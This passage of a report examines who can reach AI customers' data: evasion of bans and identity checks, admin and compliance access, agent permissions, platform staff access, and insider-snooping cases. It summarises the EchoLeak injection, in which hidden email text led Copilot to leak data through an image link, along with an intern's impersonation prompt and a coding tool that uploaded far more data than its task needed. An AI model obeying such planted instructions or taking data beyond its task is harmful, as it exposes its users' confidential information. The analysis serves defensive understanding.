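None of these signals is strong alone, and honest customers vastly outnumber copiers, so even a small error rate means wrongly suspecting many honest customers. The US agencies' proposal to subtly alter answers to suspected copiers therefore deserves particular caution. A customer who is wrongly blocked can at least complain, but one who is given altered answers may build the errors into a product without knowing it.

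Bans are also slow to stop people who have accounts in reserve. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, which relay operators also used for requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban them together. This should make the accounts harder to replace, but they keep working during the investigation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also share evidence through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which should help because copiers spread their requests across several providers.

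Making a model less useful to copiers may sometimes work better than bans. Z.AI gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, both of which they thought had weaker safeguards.

### How much identity checks help

Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters used most often. It doesn't ask every customer for identification, but it can demand proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. Checking on suspicion spares most customers the trouble, but it depends on accurate detection signals.

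The value of a check depends on how long a false account survives after passing it:

added cost per exchange = cost of passing the check ÷ exchanges before the ban

The accounts in Anthropic's letter about Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. If passing an identity check cost a fraudster $20, an invented figure, the check would add less than 2 cents to the cost of each exchange. Passing checks for 25,000 accounts would cost $500,000, which a company of Alibaba's size could afford. If the operator banned each account after 50 exchanges, the same check would add 40 cents per exchange. Identity checks and fast detection therefore make each other more effective.

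Identity checks also make bans last longer. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the platform that served biologists. Its operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. A strict check would have required a new real person for each account. Still, Lawfare argues that resellers will adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban because the trade is so lucrative, and they could pay people to pass the checks for them.

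Some criminals get access without paying for it. The Russian-speaking group that wanted an unreleased Claude model also ran fake verification pages that passed a victim's details on to a real identity check. The victim completed the check honestly, and the group then took over the verified session, so the service gave the group access even though it had verified the victim's identity correctly.

A stolen API key also lets an unverified person use the platform without a new identity check, because the operator verified the key's owner months earlier. Hardware security keys don't help because they protect only logins, and a list of approved network addresses fails if the thief is working from inside the customer's own network.

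In the Mythos case, the contractor would presumably have passed an identity check, because they were a real person with a legitimate job. Anthropic could have prevented the misuse only by limiting what the contractor's login could access or by noticing what its users were doing with it.

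## What administrators and AI agents can see inside a customer's organisation

The contractor in the Mythos case apparently had more access than the job required, but a customer's own administrators have wide access by design. An employer that buys ChatGPT or Claude for its staff can often access what they type, and the AI tools it connects to its files may be able to read more than any single employee can.

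### What a workspace owner can read

OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* tells members that their administrator may be able to access, export, audit, retain and delete their prompts, files and outputs. Administrators may also see sign-ins, device details and which features a member uses. They can choose to share the data with OpenAI to improve its models.

ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers can export conversations in bulk for compliance. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the customer connects its own software to a feed of workspace logs. The software may search for evidence for a lawsuit, look for confidential material leaving the organisation, or watch for break-ins. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, so a customer that needs them for longer has to download them regularly.

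Members can lock a chat with a PIN, but the compliance log still includes the chat's messages. The PIN helps keep out a colleague who sits down at an unattended computer. An employee who locks a chat about a medical problem could easily think the PIN also keeps the employer out.

The customer's software needs an admin key to collect the logs, and only a workspace owner can create one that reads conversation messages. Ordinary administrators can grant access to some narrower logs, such as sign-ins. These limits follow the principle of least privilege, but according to OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console*, an owner's new key can default to all permissions and no expiry date. An owner who only wants a usage report might therefore create a key that can read everyone's conversations and paste it into a vendor's dashboard.

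These keys stop working if their creator loses the necessary role or if OpenAI or the customer deactivates the creator's account. This prevents keys from working after their creators leave, but it could also stop a company's legal archive from updating on the day an owner resigns. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* explains that the developer platform has separate admin keys, which only organisation owners can create.

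Anthropic gives the most power to a single account, the Primary Owner. On Team and Enterprise plans, this person can request exports that may contain members' conversations, files and usage patterns, according to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* Enterprise customers also have a compliance interface, which only the Primary Owner can switch on, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. Other owners can then create keys for their own organisation, but administrators below them don't see the settings page.

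A compliance key needs one permission to read chats and another to delete them. Deletion through the interface is immediate and permanent. Separating the two permissions protects against a faulty archiving program erasing the chats it was supposed to copy. It protects less against a dishonest Primary Owner, who can create a key with both permissions.

Microsoft and Google offer similar powers through tools that companies already use to search email. Microsoft stores Copilot prompts and answers in a hidden part of the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them with its Purview software. Google's Vault can search and export Gemini conversations.

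Members can delete some evidence before anyone copies it. Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* explains that when a member deletes a chat, its text and attached files are deleted too. The employer can see that the chat existed and when the member deleted it, but can't recover the text. Anthropic therefore recommends regularly exporting every chat changed since the last export. An investigator can also request copies of the chats of up to ten named people at a time, but those people can still delete their chats.

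The copies aren't always exact, either. Anthropic stores some Word files and PDFs only as extracted text, which it returns under the original file name, so a lawyer who needs the original document has to find it elsewhere.

### Did OpenAI widen administrators' access in 2026?

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded new wording on OpenAI's enterprise privacy page between 22 and 28 May. The page had previously said that "only end users can view their conversations", but the new version said that workspace administrators could view, access, export and delete them. The change also gave administrators, instead of each user, control over how long conversations are kept.

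OpenAI's current pages confirm that administrators have these powers, but they were not new for the Enterprise plan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Evaluating ChatGPT Enterprise for "Learn-a-Lot!"* (2024), a law firm's worksheet for charities, quotes OpenAI's terms from November 2024, under which Enterprise and Edu administrators could already get a log of conversations through the compliance interface. An older guide, Usercentrics' *OpenAI ChatGPT privacy policy*, adds that Enterprise administrators set the retention period, while members of the smaller Team plan controlled their own. OpenAI has since renamed Team as Business. The sentences it replaced in May therefore probably described that plan, and the change gave both plans the Enterprise wording.

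It is unclear from OpenAI's documents whether the owner of a Business workspace can read members' chats. OpenAI's notice about managed accounts covers Business, and its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says administrators of an "Enterprise or business account" may access content. But its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, list access to content as a power of Enterprise administrators only. *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says that members' chats are not automatically visible to others and that a Business workspace has no data export. Another help page says OpenAI doesn't let Business owners see all private chats "by default".

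OpenAI has probably reserved the power in its notices without giving Business owners a general tool for using it. Members would still be wise to assume that their employer can read their chats, because OpenAI could add one without changing the notice.

Members were also unlikely to notice the change. When ConductAtlas recorded another small revision in July, OpenAI's privacy page still listed its last update as 8 January 2026.

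### What employers need and what employees object to

A company that expects a lawsuit usually has to preserve relevant records, which could include an engineer's conversation with a chatbot about a product defect. A company may also need to find out whether somebody pasted a customer list into a prompt. Regulated businesses must keep records for longer. US brokers, for example, must keep business communications for at least three years, while OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days. It isn't settled how far that duty covers prompts to an AI model, but a cautious bank will probably keep them.

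These are good reasons to search conversations after something has happened, but not for a manager to browse them. But a company can't retrieve what it hasn't kept, so searching one person's chats often depends on having an archive of everybody's. The archive is also outside the AI platform, where the platform's roles and permissions no longer protect it. OpenAI lists more than a dozen vendors whose products can take in its compliance data, and each customer has to decide who may search the copy.

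Employees can reasonably object to treating these archives like email. People write emails for somebody else to read, but they often use a chatbot to think aloud. Someone might ask how to word a complaint about a manager, or whether a symptom needs a doctor, before deciding whether to tell anyone. An employee may also have started chatting before the employer had any control of the account. OpenAI warns that a self-managed account can become a managed one if an organisation claims its email domain, and that the administrator may then gain access to the account's data.

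OpenAI advises members to use a personal account for anything they want to keep outside their organisation. That works for the question about the symptom, but using a personal account for the hospital letter described earlier would take a patient's details out of the employer's control and put them under consumer terms.

OpenAI's contract makes the customer responsible for obtaining members' consent. In Europe, employers can rely on that consent only to a limited extent, because data protection regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Employers normally need another legal basis, such as a legitimate business interest, and have to tell staff what they are doing.

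In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose company dismissed him after reading his messages on a work account, some of them to his fiancée and his brother. The court ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. It said they should have examined whether the company had warned him in advance about the extent of the monitoring, whether it had a good enough reason, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. A notice that an administrator "may be able to" read chats is a start, but the employer also has to tell employees who will read them and on what grounds.

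German works councils, which represent employees, also have a say over technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. One reason was that the staff used private accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did. That reason wouldn't apply to a managed workspace. US law generally gives employers more freedom to monitor their own systems, although since 2022 New York has required them to give new employees written notice of monitoring.

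### Whose rights does an agent use?

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as reading a mailbox or updating a database. It has to log in to those tools with a person's account or a system account, and the rights it gets from that account are its inherited permissions.

In OpenAI's ChatGPT Business, a member can write a task that runs on a schedule and share it with a colleague. The colleague gets the instructions and the schedule, but not the creator's previous results or the credentials for connected apps. If the colleague schedules the task, it runs as a separate copy with the colleague's own access, so sharing a task that summarises the creator's inbox doesn't give the colleague access to that inbox.

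A program that tests new code each night may need to run when nobody is logged in, and it shouldn't stop when its author leaves the company. OpenAI offers service accounts in Codex for this kind of work. A service account can be safer than a borrowed employee login because an administrator can limit it to one task, but it becomes dangerous when it has broad rights and many people can give it instructions.

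Let *R*(*u*) be everything that user *u* may read, *S* everything that the agent's connection allows it to read, and *R*(*a*) everything that a shared account may read. The agent can then reach:

with the user's rights: *R*(*u*) ∩ *S*

with a shared account: *R*(*a*), whoever asks

The second set doesn't depend on *u*, so an intern and the finance director get the same access unless something else checks who is asking. The database's records also show only the shared account's name, so investigators have to rely on the agent's own records to find out who asked.

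Agents can also bring the text of confidential files into compliance exports. In chats that continue in Anthropic's cloud, the exported messages include what Claude sent to its tools and what the tools returned. If a finance director asks Claude to compare two confidential contracts, the transcript may include the contracts' text. A compliance reviewer could then read passages from files that the company's document system would not let them open. Anthropic's compliance interface also covers sessions in its coding and office agents, so this could affect a lot of material.

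### The confused deputy

In his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy described the danger of a program with borrowed authority. His example was a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the machine's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

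Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and could not distinguish which one it was using for a particular file. He proposed that the user give the compiler a "capability", which combines a file's name with the right to use it, so a user without that right would have had no capability to give.

*Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026) describes an imaginary company that rushes to adopt an AI tool. The company trains the tool on internal data, connects it to live databases, and rejects proposals to limit what it can read. A week later, an intern claims in a prompt to be a board member preparing for a meeting and asks about acquisition targets. The tool answers with a list from earlier board minutes.

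Hardy's user had to know the name of the billing file, but the intern only had to write a plausible sentence. The company could instruct the model to discuss acquisitions only with board members, but the model would still have to judge a claim it can't check. The company's login system already identifies this person as an intern, so the software around the model should use that information to decide which documents the model receives.

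### A personnel file that everyone could open

Many internal AI tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a company's documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Permission-aware retrieval adds a check on the person asking:

1. The tool copies documents into a searchable index, together with the list of people who may open each one.
2. An employee asks a question, and the tool takes the employee's identity from the login.
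3. The tool finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and discards any that this employee isn't allowed to open.
4. The model receives only the remaining passages and writes an answer.

The third step has to come before the fourth because once the model has read a secret passage, the company is relying on the model not to repeat it.

This would have kept the board minutes from the intern, provided that nobody had also used them to train the model. It would not protect a file that someone had shared too widely years earlier. For example, a personnel officer in 2021 might have needed to send a colleague a spreadsheet of salaries and disciplinary warnings. When the colleague couldn't open it, the officer changed the setting to "everyone in the company", and both then forgot about it. Nobody else opened the file for five years, because nobody else knew its name or had a reason to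 look in that folder.

Then the company introduces an AI search tool. A team leader who is planning a difficult conversation asks how the company has handled repeated lateness. The tool finds a passage about a written warning, confirms that the team leader has permission to open the spreadsheet, and gives an answer that names the colleague who was warned.

The table shows what the tool would do with the same question under different settings.

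| | Tool checks the asker's rights | Tool relies on a shared account with access to all files |
|---|---|---|
| Only the personnel department may open the file | Doesn't use the file | Can reveal the warning |
| All staff may open the file | Can reveal the warning | Can reveal the warning |

The company had given too many people access to the file. The team leader did nothing wrong, and the tool followed its permissions. The mistake had been harmless because the file was hard to find, but a tool that searches by meaning can turn it up easily. Switching the tool off would hide the file again, but anyone who came across it could still open it.

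The company should therefore look for files that are open to all staff before it connects the tool. Norris and colleagues recommend examining the data before any training or retrieval, and checking whether the model's users would normally have access to all of it. For a large company this could mean reviewing millions of files. In 2024 Microsoft introduced a temporary measure that let customers who weren't ready restrict Copilot's company-wide search to at most 100 approved sites.

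Even after the personnel department corrects the setting, the tool may continue to use the file until it next updates its copy of the permissions. Checking permissions in the original system each time someone asks a question would prevent this but slow the tool somewhat. Summaries can also leak information. If a personnel manager asks for an overview of recent warnings and saves it in a team folder, anyone with access to the folder can read it, even if they can't open the original spreadsheet.

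Access is hardest to control when a company trains a model on its data, because the model's weights have no separate access list for each document. Anyone who can use the model may be able to extract what it learned, sometimes word for word. Norris and colleagues note that it can be difficult to "untrain" a model, so a company that trains one on personnel records should restrict the whole model to people allowed to read those records.

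### When the instructions come from outside

An agent that uses only the asker's rights can still become a confused deputy if somebody else gives it instructions. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. The attacker would send an employee an email containing instructions disguised as ordinary text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the hidden instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would send that information to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

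The employee didn't have to click on anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft fixed it before Aim published the details and said it had not affected any customers.

Permission-aware retrieval would have approved every step, since the employee was entitled to read both the email and the documents. The attacker needed a way to get the information out, and Copilot provided one. A company can reduce this risk by preventing agents that read outside messages from sending data to outside addresses. Norris and colleagues suggest that a person should approve certain actions before they take effect. This is sensible for a payment or a message to a stranger, but someone who has to approve a hundred routine steps a day will probably stop reading them.

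### Stolen tokens from connected applications

A connected application usually holds a token, a credential that lets it use another service without asking the customer for a password each time. Anyone who steals the token can use it in the same way, without having to trick the application. The thief can bypass the customer's login checks because the customer has already approved the connection.

In August 2025 attackers did this with Drift, an AI chat tool for company websites. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. The attackers had accessed Salesloft's GitHub account at times between March and June, and later obtained customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems. From 8 to at least 18 August they used the tokens to copy customers' records from Salesforce. Google, which investigated the thefts, counted more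 than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. Customers often paste these into support requests, so one company's records can expose another's credentials. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data taken from its Salesforce account. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

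Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, which ended the attackers' access through them. Until then, a customer with strict rules for its own staff could still lose its records through a supplier. Tokens with narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, since a website chat tool may need to create a sales contact but rarely needs to export years of support cases. Customers could also have limited the network addresses from which Drift's tokens worked.

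## How platform staff reach customer data, and cases of misuse

A customer can restrict its own administrators and connected apps, but it can't set permissions for the AI company's staff and contractors, some of whom have to read conversations to do their jobs. AI companies have published little about how often these workers misuse their access, so most of the evidence comes from older platforms, where employees looked up teenagers, reporters and dissidents.

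### Why staff open conversations

Staff usually open a user's conversation to answer a request for help, review possible abuse flagged by a system, fix a fault, rate the model's answers or comply with the law. OpenAI lists all of these purposes for its consumer products. It says that authorised staff and outside service providers may read content only as needed for these purposes, and that it logs every access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI (the maker of Grok, formerly xAI) describe some of these purposes in detail and others barely at all.

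Support is the least troubling route to customer data because the user starts it. According to a clause archived by ConductAtlas, OpenAI's outside support firms process customer data only if the customer chooses to share it in the support case. Anthropic lets employees read a conversation that a user has agreed to share as feedback. But under the May version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), users who send feedback with their saved history turned off also send Google their last 24 hours of chats, so a reviewer may see conversations unrelated to the feedback.

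Users can't opt out of abuse review. Anthropic's employees can't read consumer conversations by default, but designated members of its Trust and Safety team may do so to enforce its usage policy. Google uses human reviewers for safety even when a user has turned off saved history. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) says that automated technology and people review interactions with its AI. OpenAI has said that it is developing features to keep conversations private even from its employees, but that it may still send the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, to human reviewers.

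It is harder to tell when staff can read customer data for debugging. OpenAI's list includes troubleshooting, and an engineer may open a user's chat for this even if that user hasn't complained. Google lists fixing bugs among its reasons for processing Gemini data. Anthropic listed debugging as a use of personal data in a privacy policy it has since replaced, but its help page on access to conversations doesn't mention it. The two may be consistent, because an engineer can often trace a fault from error codes without reading the conversation. If Quest headset users allow Meta to store their voice recordings, trained reviewers process them to improve, troubleshoot and train Meta's products.

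Rating answers for training probably exposes more text to more people than any other kind of access. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, described a study that found six leading US companies feed users' inputs back into their models, and some don't let users opt out. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history.

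Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes a similar process. The company removes the link to the user's ID before any review and limits access to a small number of staff who work on training. A name or address that the user typed would still be in the chat, so Anthropic also says it will filter or obscure sensitive details. A user could easily miss this form of access, because Anthropic's page on data protection mentions only feedback and enforcement as exceptions to its rule against employees reading chats.

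SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) lets authorised personnel review content for "specific business purposes, including" product improvement, security, misuse and legal duties. The word "including" allows for purposes that the terms don't name. An earlier version gave this right to "a limited number" of personnel. The October 2026 version omits those words, so the terms no longer promise to keep the group small, though the change may be only redrafting.

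All five companies answer legal demands, which can expose conversations to people with no connection to the user or the AI company. In 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in a copyright suit brought by the New York Times and other publishers.

Users can't tell from these policies how many chats people read. Google refers only to "a subset". *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that governments should require companies to publish how often they access conversation histories internally. OpenAI says it logs every access, so it could presumably count how often this happens.

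### Standing and temporary access

Someone who may need to read customer data next month doesn't need to be able to read it today. With just-in-time access, an engineer asks for a right when a task requires it, and the system withdraws the right after a set time. Suppose 500 engineers have standing access to customer data around the clock. In one day that gives

500 engineers × 24 hours = 12,000 person-hours of exposure

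If the company removes the standing access and grants ten requests for an hour each, the total is

10 grants × 1 hour = 10 person-hours

The exposure falls by a factor of 1,200 when counting all 24 hours of the day, which makes sense for stolen passwords because they also work at night. For snooping by the engineers themselves, an eight-hour day might be more realistic. That gives 4,000 person-hours, still 400 times the exposure of the ten grants.

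This sum measures the opportunity for misuse, not the harm done. A program can copy a great many conversations in an hour if the grant covers the whole database, so a grant also has to specify whose data it covers. Just-in-time access fails unnoticed when the system approves every request automatically, or when engineers renew week-long grants every week.

Requiring an open ticket for each request makes it harder for staff to access customer data without a work reason. But the software can't check that the ticket is genuine. A support agent who is curious about a former partner might open a false one, and a general debugging ticket may not name any customer.

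When access to customer data requires a second person's approval, that person can question a weak justification, and a thief with one stolen login can't approve their own request. But colleagues who trust each other approve requests quickly, particularly when they receive forty a day and have never had reason to refuse one. An approver who reports to the requester is in an even weaker position to refuse. Companies that take this control seriously therefore need approvers from outside the team who understand the task well enough to say no.

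Operators also need an emergency override, often called "break-glass" access, because waiting for approval could prolong an outage. It can undo much of the benefit of temporary access. If 20 on-call engineers can use the override at any time, they add

20 × 24 = 480 person-hours

This is 48 times the exposure of the ten ordinary grants. An employee who wants to avoid questions will choose the override if nobody checks how people use it. It helps to keep the on-call group small, alert a manager immediately, and require a written explanation the next day.

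### Asking the customer first

Some cloud companies let customers approve staff access to their content. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a Microsoft 365 engineer who needs a customer's content to solve a support case first asks a Microsoft manager. If the manager agrees, the customer's chosen approver has 12 hours to accept or refuse the request before it expires. Google Cloud's Access Approval also asks the customer to approve access. A related product, Access Transparency, gives customers a log of what Google's staff did with their content and why, including the support case if there was one.

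Anthropic now offers something similar for its strongest models. Eligible organisations can choose to have access transparency logs and encryption keys that they manage themselves. The logs let a customer ask about a reviewer's access to a conversation afterwards, but they don't prevent that access.

Customer approval has large exceptions. Microsoft doesn't use Lockbox for legal demands or for emergencies outside its normal procedures, and an engineer may come across customer data by accident while repairing the platform. The customer has to trust the operator to send every other request through the system. The customer's approver can also become careless, especially when a service is down and the engineer needs a quick answer to fix it.

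These products are for organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't ask individual users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for permission before a reviewer opens a flagged chat. They could hardly ask during an abuse review without warning the suspect, but in a support case the user is already talking to the company, and asking would take a few seconds.

### Summaries that hide individuals

For some purposes staff don't need to read individual conversations at all. Anthropic built Clio, a system that describes how people use Claude, and published its method in December 2024:

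1. Claude reads each conversation and extracts facts such as its topic, leaving out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. The system discards groups that come from too few people, and Claude writes a title and description for each of the rest.
4. Claude checks these descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them.

According to an October 2025 version of its help page, Anthropic gives employees no access to raw conversations when it uses Clio for research or to study overall usage. An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with job applications, but wouldn't see anyone's CV. If only three patients of one clinic had asked about a rare disease, the third step should remove their group.

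That promise is limited, because Anthropic has also used Clio to look for misuse, and in that work a suspicious group can lead authorised staff back to individual accounts. A summary can also be wrong or contain a detail that the model failed to recognise as identifying. Clio removes one common excuse for browsing, curiosity about how people use the product, but staff still need another way to reach customer data for most of the tasks described above. A support agent can't restore a customer's lost chat from a summary of thousands of people's chats.

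### Servers that staff can't open

Apple went further with Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. The server processes a request and then deletes it. Apple left out the remote login tools administrators normally use, so its engineers can't log in to inspect a server, even during an outage. Only a fixed set of logs and measurements can leave the machine.

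Apple also publishes the software that runs on these servers so outside researchers can inspect it. Before sending a request, the phone uses remote attestation to confirm that the server is running a published version, and encrypts it for that server. An outside relay hides the user's network address, which makes it difficult for Apple or an attacker to steer one person's requests to a compromised machine.

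This is the strongest of these designs because it doesn't depend on an employee's restraint or a manager's attention. It can still fail if the published software has an unnoticed flaw or someone tampers with the hardware. Users also still have to trust Apple to some extent, because it designs the hardware.

An AI company that wants to find attacks spread over many requests can't copy Apple's approach, because Apple's servers keep nothing to compare. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, described earlier, is a compromise that lets OpenAI's automated systems read the stored text but not its staff. Tetali lists incidents among the unsolved problems. Engineers may need the access that the design blocks in order to diagnose a serious failure.

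### Snooping at Google, Uber and Ring

In July 2010 Google dismissed a site reliability engineer, one of the people who keep its servers running, reportedly after a complaint. The news site Gawker reported that he had looked into the accounts of at least four teenagers he had met through a technology group in Seattle. When a 15-year-old boy wouldn't name his new girlfriend, the engineer reportedly found her name and number through the boy's Google Voice call records and threatened to phone her. Google confirmed that he had broken its privacy rules, but the details come from Gawker's sources. The company promised to spend far more time auditing its logs and acknowledged that it had previously dismissed another engineer for a privacy breach.

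Uber had a tool called "God View", which showed the locations of its cars and of the customers who had ordered them. Two former employees told BuzzFeed News that many of the company's office staff could use it. In November 2014 a BuzzFeed reporter took an Uber to the company's New York office and found Uber's general manager for the city waiting outside. He told her he had been tracking her. Uber investigated and disciplined him.

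Uber agreed with New York's attorney general in January 2016 to restrict access to riders' locations. It also paid $20,000 for reporting a separate data breach too late. The FTC alleged in 2017 that Uber had promised to monitor employees' access closely, built an automated monitoring system, and stopped using it within a year. Uber settled without a fine. In sworn testimony for a lawsuit, a former Uber investigator alleged that employees had also looked up celebrities and former partners, but no court ruled on whether this was true.

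Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, once let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine view and download any customer's videos, according to the FTC's 2023 complaint. Over about three months in 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A female colleague reported him, but her supervisor at first said it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring dismissed the man only after the supervisor noticed that he was watching women's videos.

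Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds. It denied breaking the law and said it had fixed the problems years before. Because the case was settled, no court tested the FTC's account. Still, the supervisor's alleged reply illustrates how a second person's judgement can fail when everybody has access to everything, because an employee who watches thousands of videos can appear to be doing normal work.

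### Access used for a government and an employer

Twitter employed Ahmad Abouammo to work with media figures in the Middle East and Ali Alzabarah to maintain its systems. Neither needed users' private details for his job, but both could look up email addresses and phone numbers. US prosecutors said that in 2015 Alzabarah looked up more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi Arabia. The Saudi authorities had also sent Twitter emergency requests about the users of at least 33 of those accounts. If the allegation is true, the government was using an employee to get around the company's legal review.

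Twitter questioned Alzabarah in December 2015. The New York Times later reported that Western intelligence officials had warned the company about him. He told his managers that he had acted out of curiosity, and flew to Saudi Arabia the next day, so no court has tried the charges against him. Abouammo had received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

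At TikTok, employees misused data on the company's behalf. In October 2022 Forbes reported that an internal audit team at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, planned to monitor the locations of specific Americans. TikTok denied the report. Two months later ByteDance admitted that members of the team had obtained the IP addresses of two journalists, one who had written for BuzzFeed and Forbes and one at the Financial Times, and data about a few people connected to them. They were trying to find out which employees were meeting the journalists and leaking information.

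The attempt failed to identify anyone, and ByteDance dismissed four employees. The company's admission makes the basic facts more certain than those in the Ring case, though it was investigating itself. The case also shows that requiring staff to give a reason for access is a limited safeguard, since investigating a leak is a real task for an audit team and a manager who wanted the leak stopped might well have approved the search.

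### Twitter's stolen administrator tools

On 15 July 2020 hackers took over Twitter accounts belonging to Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Apple and others, and used them to ask for bitcoin. They had phoned Twitter employees, posing as the company's technical support, and persuaded them to enter their passwords on a fake login page. The first logins didn't give the hackers control of user accounts, but New York's financial regulator found that they used those logins to read internal pages and learn which employees to phone next.

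With the right employee's login, the hackers could change an account's email address and reset its password. They targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45 and opened the private messages of 36. The fraud brought in about $118,000. One hacker, who was 17 at the time, accepted a three-year sentence.

None of the employees meant any harm. Reuters reported that more than a thousand Twitter staff and contractors could use these tools, so the hackers had many people to try. Hardware security keys would have made the false login page useless. Requiring a second person to approve changes to famous accounts would also have helped, because the hackers would have had to deceive two people at about the same time.

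### Contractors, uploads and an acquisition

There is no comparable publicly known case of an AI company's employee looking up a particular person's conversations. The public cases concern what contractors read as part of their work and where data went.

In August 2025 Business Insider reported that contractors hired to improve Meta's AI had read users' personal details in real conversations (summarised in Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*). In some cases Meta itself had supplied users' names, locations and hobbies to make answers more personal, according to documents described in The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data*. Meta replied in Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them how to handle it.

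The contractors were doing what Meta had hired them to do, so this wasn't insider misuse, but it casts doubt on how well Meta limited what they saw. A reviewer can probably judge whether an answer about anxiety was kind and accurate without knowing the user's name. For reviewers rating personalised answers, Meta could replace the user's real details with an invented name and hobby.

OpenAI also discloses how contractors get the ChatGPT conversations they read. Its help page says that it may send portions of users' content to outside firms for annotation and safety work. For subcontractors that handle business customers' data on their own systems, OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* requires a written plan covering storage, transfers and deletion, which every team member must acknowledge before seeing the data. This makes the rules clear, but like Facebook's certificates of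 deletion, it relies on the signer's honesty.

AI companies sometimes collect data they shouldn't have. In July 2026 SpaceXSI, then called SpaceXAI, deleted customer data after its coding tool, Grok Build, uploaded sensitive information. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that in one test the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much. It was unclear whether anyone had accessed customers' files or how customers could verify the deletion. Leaving the files on customers' computers would have protected the data better than restricting staff access to it.

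A different concern arose at Cursor, whose AI coding tool has access to its customers' software. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Before the deal closed, Cursor was developing Grok Bot, an AI agent for SpaceX. In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor engineers had found a potential problem in the weeks before the agent's August launch.

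This report of an internal investigation doesn't establish that customers' data reached SpaceX, or that SpaceX trained a model on it. On its June 2026 privacy page, archived by ConductAtlas, Cursor promised not to train on customer data if the customer switched on Privacy Mode. An acquisition can make such a promise harder to keep because the same engineers may be serving their customers and building a product for the new owner. Their access to the data may be legitimate for the first job and a breach of the promise for the second, and the software can't distinguish between the two.

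### Which controls would have helped

In the Google, Uber, Ring and Twitter cases, employees could reach far more data than their current task required. Outsiders or colleagues often noticed the problem before the company's own monitoring detected it: a reporter in the Uber case, a co-worker in the Ring case and, reportedly, intelligence officials in the Twitter case. The public cases may overstate how often this happens, because a company that catches an employee by checking its logs has little reason to announce it. Google's earlier dismissal of an employee, for example, became public only because of the later one.

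The snooping engineers at Google and Ring lost their jobs, whereas Abouammo went to prison because he had worked for a foreign government. The threat of dismissal does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to get caught.

The table gives a judgement, based on the accounts above, of whether three controls would have prevented each incident.

| Case | Temporary access for a stated task | Second person's approval | User's approval |
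|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer | Probably; no task involved the teenagers | Probably | Yes |
| Uber's "God View" | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Ring employee | Partly; he might have claimed to be testing | Doubtful, given the supervisor's first reply | Yes |
| Twitter, Saudi Arabia | Partly; he could have invented tasks | Probably, for thousands of lookups | Yes |
| TikTok audit team | No; the leak was the task | Only if the approver was independent | Yes |
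| Twitter takeover | Partly; fewer useful logins to steal | Probably | Yes, if the owner had to confirm changes |
| Meta contractors | No; reading chats was the task | No | Only for users who refused |

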